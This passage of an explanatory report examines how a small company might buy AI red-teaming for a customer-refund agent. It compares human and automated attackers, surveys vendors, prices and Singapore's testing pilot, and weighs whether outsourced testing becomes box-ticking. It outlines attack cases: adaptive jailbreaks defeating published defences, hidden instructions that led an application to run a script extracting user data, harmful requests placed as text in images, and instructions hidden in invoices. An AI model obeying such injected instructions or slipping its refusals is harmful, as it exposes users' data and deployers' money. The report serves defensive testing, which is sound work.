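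All the authors work at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and owns the automated red-teaming platform discussed earlier, so the company benefits if automated attacks outperform human ones. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, also from Dreadnode, cites AIRTBench, a 2025 benchmark in which models attack without human help. The best models solved up to 61% of its 70 challenges. Those models are now more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better.

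### Contestants against published defences

People did better in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through, often after testing them with fixed lists of old attacks. Attackers that adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and a top prize of $8,000. At least one participant succeeded in every contest scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

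The appendix compares people with an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its most promising attacks, on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios within 800 queries each, and people collectively succeeded in all of them. Only three individuals attempted all 29. The best succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

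Nasr and colleagues list several reasons to treat this comparison with care. Open contests attract beginners as well as experts, so the average contestant's results understate what experts can do. An attempt takes a person several minutes and a machine very little time, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal effort. People also worked harder on some scenarios than on others. Counting any contestant's success as a success for the whole group gave people many independent starts, while the automated search had only one.

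The choice of how to count people can decide the winner:

| Comparison | What counts as the human result | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's replica of the contest | Probably the average collected attack | 13% | 84% |
| Mulla and colleagues | Each user's result on each challenge, working by hand | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Nasr and colleagues | The best person to attempt everything | 75% | 69% |
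| Nasr and colleagues | Any success by anyone | 100% | 69% |

A small developer that hires a tester usually gets one or two people, so the row for the best individual is the most relevant. Its data come from three volunteers and a 2025 automated search that used an ordinary model as the attacker. GPT-Red's results suggest that an automated attacker would outperform the best individual today, at least for single attacks with stated goals.

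### What experts do before and after the attack

The contests leave out much of what a professional red team does. The organisers chose the target, the place for the attack, the goal and the rule for success, all of which an expert normally has to work out.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best published account of this work. It draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team between 2021 and October 2024. Its first lesson is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it, because the same model poses very different risks when it helps with creative writing than when it summarises patient records. The team starts with the damage that could occur and works backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. A team that starts from a list of attacks can spend days on encoded prompts that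 a small model can't decode.

Experts also look beyond the model. In one operation, the team used prompts in a less widely used language to learn which internal functions an application had. It then planted hidden instructions that made the application write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. This required someone to notice that three modest weaknesses added up to a serious one. The team wrote the prompts by hand, and Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that combining simple methods often works as well as elaborate mathematical attacks on the model.

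The team found some harms that no benchmark measured yet. When newer models seemed more persuasive than older ones, the team investigated whether criminals could use one to run scams. It connected a model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software and produced a working demonstration of an automated phone scammer. A benchmark can only measure harms that its makers have already thought of. The team also plays ordinary users who run into failures by accident, a role that nobody had in any of the contests.

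These are a red team's accounts of its own successes, so they don't show how many of the same flaws an automated attacker would have found. They also predate GPT-Red, which writes and runs its own code to compare versions of an attack. An automated attacker with access to the whole system and plenty of time may now be able to link three weaknesses. Microsoft's team built PyRIT because it had too many products to test by hand, and one of the team's eight lessons is that automation helps cover more of the risks.

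Once experts have found a flaw, software can often repeat the test. The Microsoft team discovered that a model that refused typed requests for illegal content would often comply when the same request appeared as text on an image. A beginner can now run that test in minutes with PyRIT's image converter, but can't use it to discover the next flaw of that kind.

Specialist knowledge matters most when someone has to judge the result. A model might give a confident, detailed answer about handling a dangerous virus, and only a biologist could say whether it would help an attacker or contains a mistake that makes it useless. Padmakumar and colleagues, who built NVIDIA's trained attacker, would have preferred human judges for its new goals, but write that deciding whether those outputs were really harmful takes specialised expertise. CSET similarly concluded at DEF CON in 2024 that organisations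 that automate their tests will probably still need subject experts.

### Giving the expert a machine

Faculty, a British AI company that tests models for large laboratories, built a system that assists experts instead of replacing them. Clarke (2026), in *Beyond manual red teaming*, describes ARES, which Faculty developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Experts sometimes have as little as ten hours to explore a whole field of misuse, so they can follow only a few lines of questioning. ARES does the broad search for them:

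- A generator writes many opening questions on a topic that the expert has chosen.
- A simulator plays the attacker in a conversation with the target.
- A rater scores each conversation for qualities such as accuracy, detail and the target's willingness to help.
- A coordinating program uses the high-scoring conversations to guide the next set of questions.

The expert can then sort the conversations by score, open a promising one and take over from any point in it.

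Seven biology experts from SecureBio tried ARES on two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B. Each expert used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another, with the order varied so that practice wouldn't favour either. They produced hundreds of conversations across their ARES sessions. The median for the manual sessions was five conversations per session, though some of those conversations ran to 50 messages.

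The experts generally gave the models higher risk scores after using ARES, but not all the increases were statistically significant. Scores for the models' willingness to help rose most clearly, and that increase was significant for both models. This is roughly what one would expect from seeing more conversations. Several participants said ARES found more detailed and usable answers. They still preferred working by hand for creative questions and for points that depended on fine details of biology, and they had mixed confidence in the automatic scores.

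The trial had only seven participants, so its results are at most an early indication, and Faculty has an interest in its own product. Clarke also lists strongly protected models among the open questions. The trial did not test ARES without an expert, so it can't show how much of the benefit a company with no biologist would get.

### What a small developer can get from a machine

The five-person company can now automate most of the work of pursuing a goal it has written down. The GPT-5.5 result is more useful to the company than GPT-Red's because a prompted attacker needs no training. A single human tester would struggle to keep up with the number of emails the attacker produces.

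It can also get some of the expert's inventiveness about methods. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), all at Microsoft, had a coding agent rewrite the program that generates attacks. The agent could add components or reorder steps instead of only rewording prompts. On models held back from the search, the resulting attacks succeeded 17 percentage points more often on average than those of the best rival method. AutoRISE needs no fine-tuning, human labels or GPUs, only access to models. However, the agent improved its strategies against a fixed scoring program, so it would search for refunds only if someone had set the program to score them.

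OpenAI found in 2024 that a capable model could also suggest specific goals for an attacker, such as getting illicit advice on how to steal a car. The company with the refund agent could ask a model for a hundred ways the agent might lose money. It would get many sensible ideas, perhaps including the out-of-office loop. But a model given only the written description can't suggest failures that depend on facts missing from it, such as that a shop accepts returns without checking what is in the box.

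The expertise that matters most for the refund agent is fairly easy to find. Its ordinary work should be judged by someone who has handled complaints and seen how customers cheat, rather than by a biologist, and the shops that use the agent already employ such people. The company could copy the ARES arrangement by running attacks overnight, ranking the conversations by what the test ledger shows, and giving an experienced clerk the top forty in the morning. The clerk could then take over the most promising conversations and try what a real customer would try next.

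## What can a small developer buy, from whom and at what price?

The five-person company can run the free tools itself, but it may prefer to pay somebody who has done this before. Vendors use "red-teaming" to mean automated scanners, weeks of specialists' time or contests among strangers, so what the company gets for its money varies a great deal. Some of the best-known testers hardly serve small companies.

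### Who sells what

Self-service platforms are usually the cheapest option. The customer connects its application, picks the attacks and reads the results on a web page. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) lists six commercial platforms: Mindgard, SPLX, Adversa AI, Gray Swan, Enkrypt AI and Dreadnode. Promptfoo also sells a paid edition to large companies. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that by July 2025 more than 30 of the 500 largest US companies used this edition and over 125,000 developers used the free one.

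In an engagement, an outside firm's staff spend a limited time learning how the client's system works and designing attacks for it. Some firms specialize in AI testing, and others are accounting or security companies that have added it to their services. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) names some of their clients in Asia. The accounting firm PwC tested tools at the banks Standard Chartered and UOB. AIDX, a specialist, has worked for the recruitment site JobStreet and for MangaChat, which makes a chatbot for children.

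Buyers should check what a firm means by "red-teaming". 7ASecurity's *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026) distinguishes a penetration test, which looks for every possible weakness, from a red-team exercise, which simulates one targeted attack to see whether the client notices and responds. The five-person company has nobody watching for attacks, so it would learn little from a red-team exercise and should ask for a penetration test, whatever the vendor calls it.

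A crowd can try far more ideas than one firm's staff. In a month-long contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. Prizes totaled $171,800, less than $3 per successful attack. That figure leaves out the expense of building and judging the contest, so it isn't what a small developer would pay. The prizes also went to only 161 of the thousands who took part, and the top ten won fast-tracked job interviews too.

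The sponsors of that contest included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which received the attack data. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the new version offers $300,000 for attacks on leading companies' models. An unknown refund agent wouldn't attract as many people. The company could offer a small bounty, with a fixed reward for each new flaw reported, but it should have people attack a copy of the agent, because a bounty on the live one would invite strangers to try to steal from its customers.

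Some evaluators work mostly for the largest laboratories. Faculty, the British company behind ARES, tests models for them, and Haize Labs did so until its sale in September 2026. Microsoft has its own network of outsiders, the External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar (2026) describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. A small developer that rents a large company's model benefits somewhat from this work, but these evaluators won't check the developer's own rules, such as those for refunds.

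### Singapore's pilot

The best public record of ordinary companies buying AI tests comes from Singapore. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the US. Every tester had to be independent of the application's builder and test the whole application rather than the underlying model.

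Most of the applications summarised documents, looked up information or extracted data. Only three used a model to direct an agent's steps, and 12 of the 17 had a person in the workflow. The clients worried mainly about wrong answers; the foundation counted 15 applications under inaccuracy and three under security. Testers red-teamed seven applications, simulated unusual but honest use of ten, wrote custom test data for nine and ran standard benchmarks on five. The pilot therefore shows more about buying AI tests in general than about red-teaming, and little about agents.

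AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes the testing of Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers. PRISM Eval used automated red-teaming to map the chatbot's responses in six areas, and Guardrails AI simulated a wide range of users. One measure was the share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered. The refund agent needs the same check because it could turn away customers with valid claims.

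The testers had more trouble preparing tests than running them. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists the main problems:

- Most participants found it hard to get or create test data that was realistic and also covered rare cases and attacks.
- Confidentiality rules restricted access to data, to the application's instructions and sometimes to the application itself.
- Connections to the application were slow or limited, and many testers couldn't see its intermediate steps, so they couldn't tell where an error began.
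- The same input produced different answers on different runs.
- Testers needed a lot of time from the clients' own experts, for example to label correct answers.

Planning took so much of the schedule that most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, though two, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, ran tens or hundreds of thousands.

Interpreting the results was also difficult. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) covers a customer-service chatbot for public agencies and utilities in Malaysia. Whether an answer was acceptable often depended on Malaysian law and culture, so AIDX built its tests from sample questions that Fourtitude supplied. AIDX also found that the attack success rate meant little without another system to compare it with. The five-person company can provide that comparison cheaply, because it still has the model from before fine-tuning.

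The organisers chose not to see any test results, so the pilot can't show how many serious failures the testers found, whether the clients fixed them, or whether some firms test better than others.

### The successor to the pilot

The foundation has turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. AI Verify Foundation (2026) reported in May that it had supported the testing of 30 applications from 14 sectors. This total evidently includes the pilot's 17, since the newest group has 13 pairs of clients and testers, so the programme has grown slowly over the year.

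The slides in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* set out the terms. Introductions are free, but the testing firm may charge for its work. The organisers were working towards paying part of the fee, on conditions that included testing in Singapore. Results stay private, as they did in the pilot, but each company and its testing firm publish a case study describing their methods, difficulties and effort. The foundation asks them to finish within three months, according to its *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* web page. On the same page, a participant from PRISM Eval complains about the cost and complexity of arranging tests and calls for access to be extended from the top laboratories to small businesses.

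A small developer anywhere can use two of the programme's products for free. The case studies show what a test plan looks like, and IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) offers voluntary guidelines that draw on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. The foundation has also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, due to open in the third quarter of 2026 (AI Verify Foundation, *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*).

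### An engagement, stage by stage

One of the newer case studies covers a system similar to the refund agent, in that text from outsiders leads to changes in financial records. Earlybird makes accounting software in which one agent reads invoices and receipts that arrive by email and writes ledger entries, a second classifies each transaction, and a third matches the entries to bank transactions. AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* describes how Knovel Engineering, a Singapore consultancy, tested the system.

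The two sides first agree on the scope, meaning which parts of the system to test and which failures to look for. Earlybird chose to look for wrong figures, trouble with poor-quality documents, leaks of financial data and malicious content in documents. Anything outside the scope goes untested, so the exclusions matter just as much. In the JobStreet engagement described in AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, AIDX tested for bias by race, gender and language but not by age, marital status or disability.

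The tester then needs access to the system. Knovel worked on a staging environment, a copy of the system kept separate from live customers. JobStreet's owner, SEEK, gave AIDX less access. AIDX sent invented candidate profiles, and SEEK ran them through the system and returned the outputs in a file. That arrangement protects the client's data, but it slows adaptive attacks because the tester can't see a reply and respond to it straight away.

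impress.ai, which sells a hiring agent, had no testing interface at all. Its chat interviews worked only through an ordinary login, as AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* explains, and its testers at Asenion had to write extra code before they could start. They also found it hard to restart conversations from the same point. The five-person company could avoid both problems by giving the tester a copy of the agent with its test ledger, a way to send emails by program, and a command that resets the fake orders.

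The threat model sets out who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. For Earlybird, the attacker is someone who can send a doctored invoice. The software also stores pairs of ledger entries and bank transactions it has matched, and skips the analysis when they recur. An attacker who got one false match into that memory might cause the same error many times. Knovel tested whether a malicious document affected how the system handled later ones. For the refund agent, the main attacker is a customer who can send emails and attachments, can't see the agent's instructions, and wants money or other people's addresses.

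Knovel attacked the system with about 100 documents. It blurred, rotated and compressed some to imitate bad phone photos, and hid instructions in others. People reviewed the results. Knovel found the memory hard to manipulate because the system takes in structured items such as dates and amounts, which leave little room for hidden instructions. The refund agent would get less of this protection because it reads whatever a customer writes.

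Testers differ on when to stop. For each type of risk, Asenion ended the test as soon as one attack succeeded. If none did, it continued until it could be 95% confident that at most 1% of attacks would succeed, which takes about 300 independent attempts with no successes. The case study's summary page instead gives a margin of error of two percentage points, so a buyer should ask which standard applies. Stopping at the first success saves money, but the client doesn't learn how many other attacks would work. The five-person company should ask the tester to record the flaw and keep testing.

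The tester then writes a report. Earlybird's published findings are that the system performed reliably, that malicious documents didn't affect later work in single-document tests, and that the memory tests "highlighted the importance" of several layers of checks. It's unclear from the last finding whether an attack on the memory worked. A published summary can be this vague, but a paying client's report should include the attack, what the system did, how often it happened and how to reproduce it.

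In a retest, the tester repeats the successful attacks after the client has made fixes, and tries variations in case the fixes blocked only the original wording. Neither the Earlybird nor the MangaChat case study mentions a retest. impress.ai and Asenion did better by turning their set-up into a process they can repeat. A small developer should put the retest in the contract and agree on its price at the start, because afterwards it would have to buy from the same firm or pay another one to learn the system.

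### What it costs

A company that can interpret the results itself can use free or cheap tools. Agent Security Index found that Enkrypt AI was the only one of the six commercial platforms to publish prices. It has a free plan and two paid plans, at $149 and $1,499 a month, which come to $1,788 and $17,988 a year. Promptfoo's free edition allows 10,000 probes a month. The 300-test scan of the refund agent described earlier would use a small part of that, though multi-turn attacks could use more.

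*Know Your GenAI Risk Profile Before You Ship*, from the little-known vendor genai.qa, advertises a three-day assessment for $2,500. The client fills in a questionnaire and provides system diagrams and access for sending sample requests, but no source code or model weights. The client gets a risk scorecard and can put the fee towards further work. One of the vendor's listed tools is Promptfoo, so the client would be paying partly for somebody to set up and interpret a free program. That could be worth $2,500 to a company where nobody has the time, but the scorecard also helps the vendor sell further work.

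For longer engagements, the Singapore case studies give the time spent but not the fees. The table converts the testers' time into money at an assumed rate of $1,000 per eight-hour day. At $2,000 a day, the figures would double.

| Client and system | Tester's time | Cost at $1,000 a day | Client's own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| impress.ai, hiring agent | 120 hours | $15,000 | 100 hours |
| MangaChat, children's chatbot | 20 days | $20,000 | Not given |
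| Earlybird, accounting agents | 25 days | $25,000 | 3 days |
| JobStreet, job-matching feature | 40 days | $40,000 | 4 days |

The pilot's tests were often smaller. Many took the client and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Even if the tester did all the work, it would cost between $6,250 and $12,500 at the same rate. Model and computing costs appear to have been minor in the pilot, but AIDX and SEEK found that these costs grow quickly when broad coverage requires many test cases.

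Running the attacks takes up surprisingly little of the bill. In the MangaChat engagement, which AI Verify Foundation's *Chatbot for Children and Youths* describes, AIDX spent:

- five days learning how the chatbot worked and planning the tests
- five days reading regulations and turning them into test scenarios
- two days connecting its tools
- three days running the tests
- five days analysing the results and writing the report

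A client can therefore save money by preparing well. The five-person company already has a list of failures, and if it also hands over written refund rules and a working test copy, the tester can start attacking sooner. Testing also takes up the client's own time. The work took impress.ai 100 hours, including 30 for configuration, development and connecting the system to Asenion's tools. The same 100 hours would occupy all five people at the refund company for half a week.

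With about $6,000 to spend, the company would do better to buy a narrow test than a shallow test of everything. At $1,000 a day, the budget would pay for one day to learn the system, three to attack the refund tool and the order lookup, one to write the report and one to retest. The company can use garak itself to check whether the model still refuses the requests it should, for tens or hundreds of dollars.

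### The takeovers of 2026

A small developer choosing a vendor also has to consider who will own it next year. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, describes bringing AI tools in-house as a theme of the year's mergers among security companies. Four of the deals involve red-teaming firms:

| Announced or reported | Firm | Buyer | Buyer's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Promptfoo | OpenAI | Build the testing into Frontier, its platform for business agents |
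| August | Enkrypt AI | Anaconda, a supplier of programming tools | Add security and compliance features to its platform |
| September | Haize Labs | Beacon, which buys small software companies | Use the team across its own companies |
| November | Dreadnode | CrowdStrike, a large security company | Add the testing to its Falcon platform |

CrowdStrike's deal to buy Dreadnode had not closed by 9 November. CrowdStrike didn't disclose the price, but *The Wall Street Journal* put it at $95 million (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). Another security company, Zscaler, owns SPLX. Three of the six commercial platforms in Agent Security Index's list have been acquired or are under agreement to be acquired.

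Some small developers will gain, because testing will come with a platform they already use. OpenAI (2026) plans to build automated red-teaming into Frontier to look for prompt injection, data leaks and tool misuse. A developer who would never have installed a scanner might run one that is already there. But Frontier's first named customers include Uber and the insurer State Farm, and the five-person company runs its own model elsewhere. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) describes Enkrypt AI's intended users as enterprises.

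Beacon's purchase could do more for small companies. Dina (2026) reports in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that Beacon owns 45 software companies with more than 22,000 customers, ranging "from campgrounds to construction companies". Those 45 companies now have access to a team that few of them could have hired and that used to test systems for the leading laboratories. Everyone else has lost an independent supplier that had run a free programme for small businesses.

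The takeovers show little sign so far of having raised prices or removed cheap products. Enkrypt AI still advertised its free and $149 plans three months after its sale. OpenAI promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version, and a new release came out in October. Its licence lets anyone copy the code and continue the project if OpenAI stops. However, the free tool gets many of its attacks from Promptfoo's cloud service, so a copy would need another source for them.

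The bigger risk is that the new owners will design these products for their largest customers. CrowdStrike plans to make Dreadnode's tests part of a wider security system, and Dreadnode's platform maps each problem to industry standards. A company with a security department could use all of that, but the refund company needs somebody to explain one failed test. It may also hesitate to use a tool that OpenAI owns to judge a model from one of OpenAI's rivals. Specialist firms such as AIDX and Knovel still sell engagements, and the company can switch vendors more easily if it keeps its attacks, refund rules and test results in its own files.

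## Does outsourcing turn safety testing into box-ticking?

The five-person company might want a test report to find out how its agent loses money, or to have something to show the shops that buy the agent. A tester who finds no problems is ideal for the second purpose but disappointing for the first. Box-ticking is testing done to obtain a document, with little effect on how the system behaves.

Evidence from pollution control, hiring and computer security suggests that outsourced testing is most likely to become box-ticking when the tested company chooses and pays the tester, the report is meant for somebody else, and nobody checks the tester's work. Hiring an outsider doesn't by itself cause box-ticking, but a small developer that buys a test to reassure its customers will often meet all three conditions.

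### The case against bought tests

A client has several ways to get the report it wants. It picks the tester, and can pick one known for easy passes. It sets the scope, as JobStreet's owner did in Singapore when its bias test left out age and disability. It usually decides who sees the result. It also pays the tester, whose repeat business depends on a client that wanted to pass.

The people who rely on the report can do little to correct this. Suppose one firm offers to test the refund agent for $6,000 and usually finds problems, while another charges $2,500 and usually doesn't. Either way, a shop owner learns only that an outside firm has red-teamed the agent. If shop owners can't tell a thorough test from a thin one, they won't pay more for an agent that had the thorough one, so the company has no commercial reason to buy the better test.

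Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) made a related argument about the large laboratories in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They concluded that offering red-teaming as an answer to every worry about a model "verges on security theater", meaning precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them. They examined six exercises, five on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and one at DEF CON, and found no agreed definition of red-teaming and no standard for disclosing results. Only three of the six had published examples of the harmful behaviour. Testers with little time tended to repeat whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so the harder risks may have gone untested.

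They also repeat an older warning from two security researchers, Wood and Duggan, that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one can make people share less about weaknesses. An engineer at the refund company who knows of a weak spot will probably point the tester to it if the aim is to fix the agent, but might keep quiet if the report is going to customers.

The paper criticizes the public claims companies make for red-teaming more than the practice itself. It covers only what companies had disclosed, and it accepts that they may use red-teaming effectively in private. Its six cases are early exercises on leading models, so they are weak evidence about a small company that buys a test today.

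### The case for them

The five-person company has nobody who could test its agent properly. An outside tester has seen other agents fail and knows attacks the founders have never heard of. It also helps that the tester did not write the refund rules, because the founders who did will mostly test for the kinds of cheating they had in mind at the time.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for large AI developers, says outsiders can either check whether a developer ran its own tests properly and drew sound conclusions, or test the system again with their own methods. Support for outside testing is strong among people who build the most powerful models. In one survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed that leading laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying such models.

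A shallow test can also be useful. If a one-day test shows that the agent will refund any order when someone emails claiming to be a manager, the company can fix that the same week. Even a company that only wants the certificate has to write down its refund rules and build a test copy of the agent, which it might never have done otherwise.

This argument fails if people rely on the test for more than it covered. Suppose the agent pays out on 3% of fraudulent emails and each refund is at most $100, so the expected loss is up to $3 per attempt. A thin test leads to a fix that halves the failure rate, which lowers the maximum expected loss to $1.50. If the founders then feel safe enough to raise the refund limit to $500, the maximum expected loss rises to $7.50, and the shops are worse off than if there had been no test.

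The Singapore pilot's results are private, so evidence on which outcome is more common has to come from other fields.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and filed a report with the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

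In practice, everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably weren't taking them all. The regulator only skimmed most reports. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

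Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new arrangement:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
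- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the repeat visits showed them to be.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would pass but look less suspicious than zeros. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

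Plants in the new arrangement also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from accurate readings because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but that evidence didn't come from random assignment. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors.

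### What carries over to AI testing

Auditors in Gujarat had the same conflict of interest as paid AI testers. Licences, rotation and workload limits hadn't solved it, but changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors largely did. This is good reason to doubt that accrediting AI testers will be enough if their clients still choose and pay them.

A pollution audit is easier to check than an AI safety test, though. The auditor measures fixed quantities at fixed places, and the law sets the limit. An AI tester chooses which attacks to try, so even an honest tester can produce a flattering report by trying few of them. Repeating a fifth of the attacks would expose invented results but wouldn't reveal attacks the tester never tried. A recheck would also have to use the same version of the agent and compare how often the attacks succeed over many attempts, since replies vary.

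Software allows a check that would be hard to arrange in a factory. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The refund company could plant five flaws in the test copy of its agent, such as an order number that bypasses the refund limit. If the tester finds only one, a report of no other flaws is weak evidence that there are none. The company would be tempted to plant flaws that are easy to find, so someone else should choose them.

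Central payment could also work on a small scale. Ten shops that use the agent could each pay $600, choose a tester for a $6,000 engagement, and get the report directly. But the factories cut their pollution because a regulator could fine them or shut them down. The refund company has no such regulator, so the shops would have to be willing to stop using the agent.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried making companies buy independent tests of AI. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish it, and tell applicants about the tool in the job listing.

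For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. Some of the rest may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Outsiders can't tell these employers from ones that broke the law, and Wright and colleagues warn lawmakers to consider how much discretion they give the companies they regulate.

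*Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, had failed to create an effective auditing regime. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, criticising how the city handled complaints and reviewed compliance. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the city had found one.

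Like AI developers who outsource red-teaming, these employers were buying outside tests of AI tools. But a bias audit compares outcomes for different groups of people and involves no attacker. The studies also don't show whether the published audits were honest. Their lesson is that a duty to test achieves little if each company can decide that the duty doesn't apply to it. A voluntary certificate could have the same weakness if the applicant chooses which parts of its product to submit.

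### Cyber Essentials

British evidence supports simple checks more strongly. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for organisations that have five basic protections in place, including firewalls and prompt software updates. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that the designers assumed attackers would use publicly known tools over the internet. Other experts suggested many more controls, but the designers stopped at five because each addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive.

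In a speech published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK's cybersecurity minister said that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier official figure of 80%. The minister went too far in taking the 92% as proof that the scheme works, because organisations that choose to get certified probably take more care anyway.

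The same gap in claims could reflect a large or small effect of certification. Suppose that 100 out of every 10,000 uncertified firms make a claim each year, compared with 8 out of every 10,000 certified firms, a 92% difference. If the certified firms were careful enough that only 40 would have claimed without the scheme, certification cut their claims by 80%. If only 10 would have claimed, it cut them by 20%. CyberSmart also notes that many certification providers include insurance, often for free. Some certified policyholders may therefore be firms that would never have bought a policy, which makes the two groups even harder to compare.

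The technology ministry, DSIT, commissioned an independent evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). In its survey, 69% of users said certification had made them more competitive, and 80% agreed that it can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. These organisations had already paid for the certificate, so their opinions don't settle the question either.

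Still, a 92% gap is large, and at least part of it is probably real. The scheme's reach is a bigger disappointment. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations, about 0.6% of the more than five million eligible, held a certificate in February 2024.

Cyber Essentials is the best support here for the view that a shallow test beats none. It suits ordinary computers because common attacks exploit the same few gaps, which have well-known fixes. Parts of the refund agent are similar, and an auditor can check in an hour that the refund tool rejects anything over $100 and that the order lookup returns only the sender's own orders. But no known setting stops prompt injection in the model inside the agent. A checklist can therefore provide much better evidence about the limits on what an agent can do than about how it responds to an email written to manipulate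 it.

### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents that combines a checklist with adversarial testing. The startup behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Its founder, Rune Kvist, compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, the report on security controls that business customers often expect from software suppliers.

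AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the standard's requirements as of 15 July, when 51 were in force. Most deal with policies, technical safeguards and records, such as a plan for security breaches or a log of the agent's actions. Six call for testing by outside experts at least every three months.

| Requirement | What the testers look for | Example for the refund agent |
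|---|---|---|
| B001 | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and other attacks | An instruction hidden in an attachment |
| C010 | Harmful replies, including offensive content, deception and risky advice | Dangerous instructions under the shop's name |
| C011 | Replies outside the agent's purpose | Medical advice |
| C012 | Other serious risks on the company's own list | Telling a customer with a valid claim that it has expired |
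| D002 | Invented facts | A promise of a replacement that the shop doesn't offer |
| D004 | Tool use that exceeds the agent's authority | A refund on somebody else's order |

These tests fit the refund agent well, and AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as an example in its filing. The company would restrict which tools the agent can use, cap its transactions and log every tool call. An outside tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, and the test report would record the criteria for passing, the findings, the fixes and the retest. A company that did all this would learn a lot about its agent, whatever it thought of the certificate.

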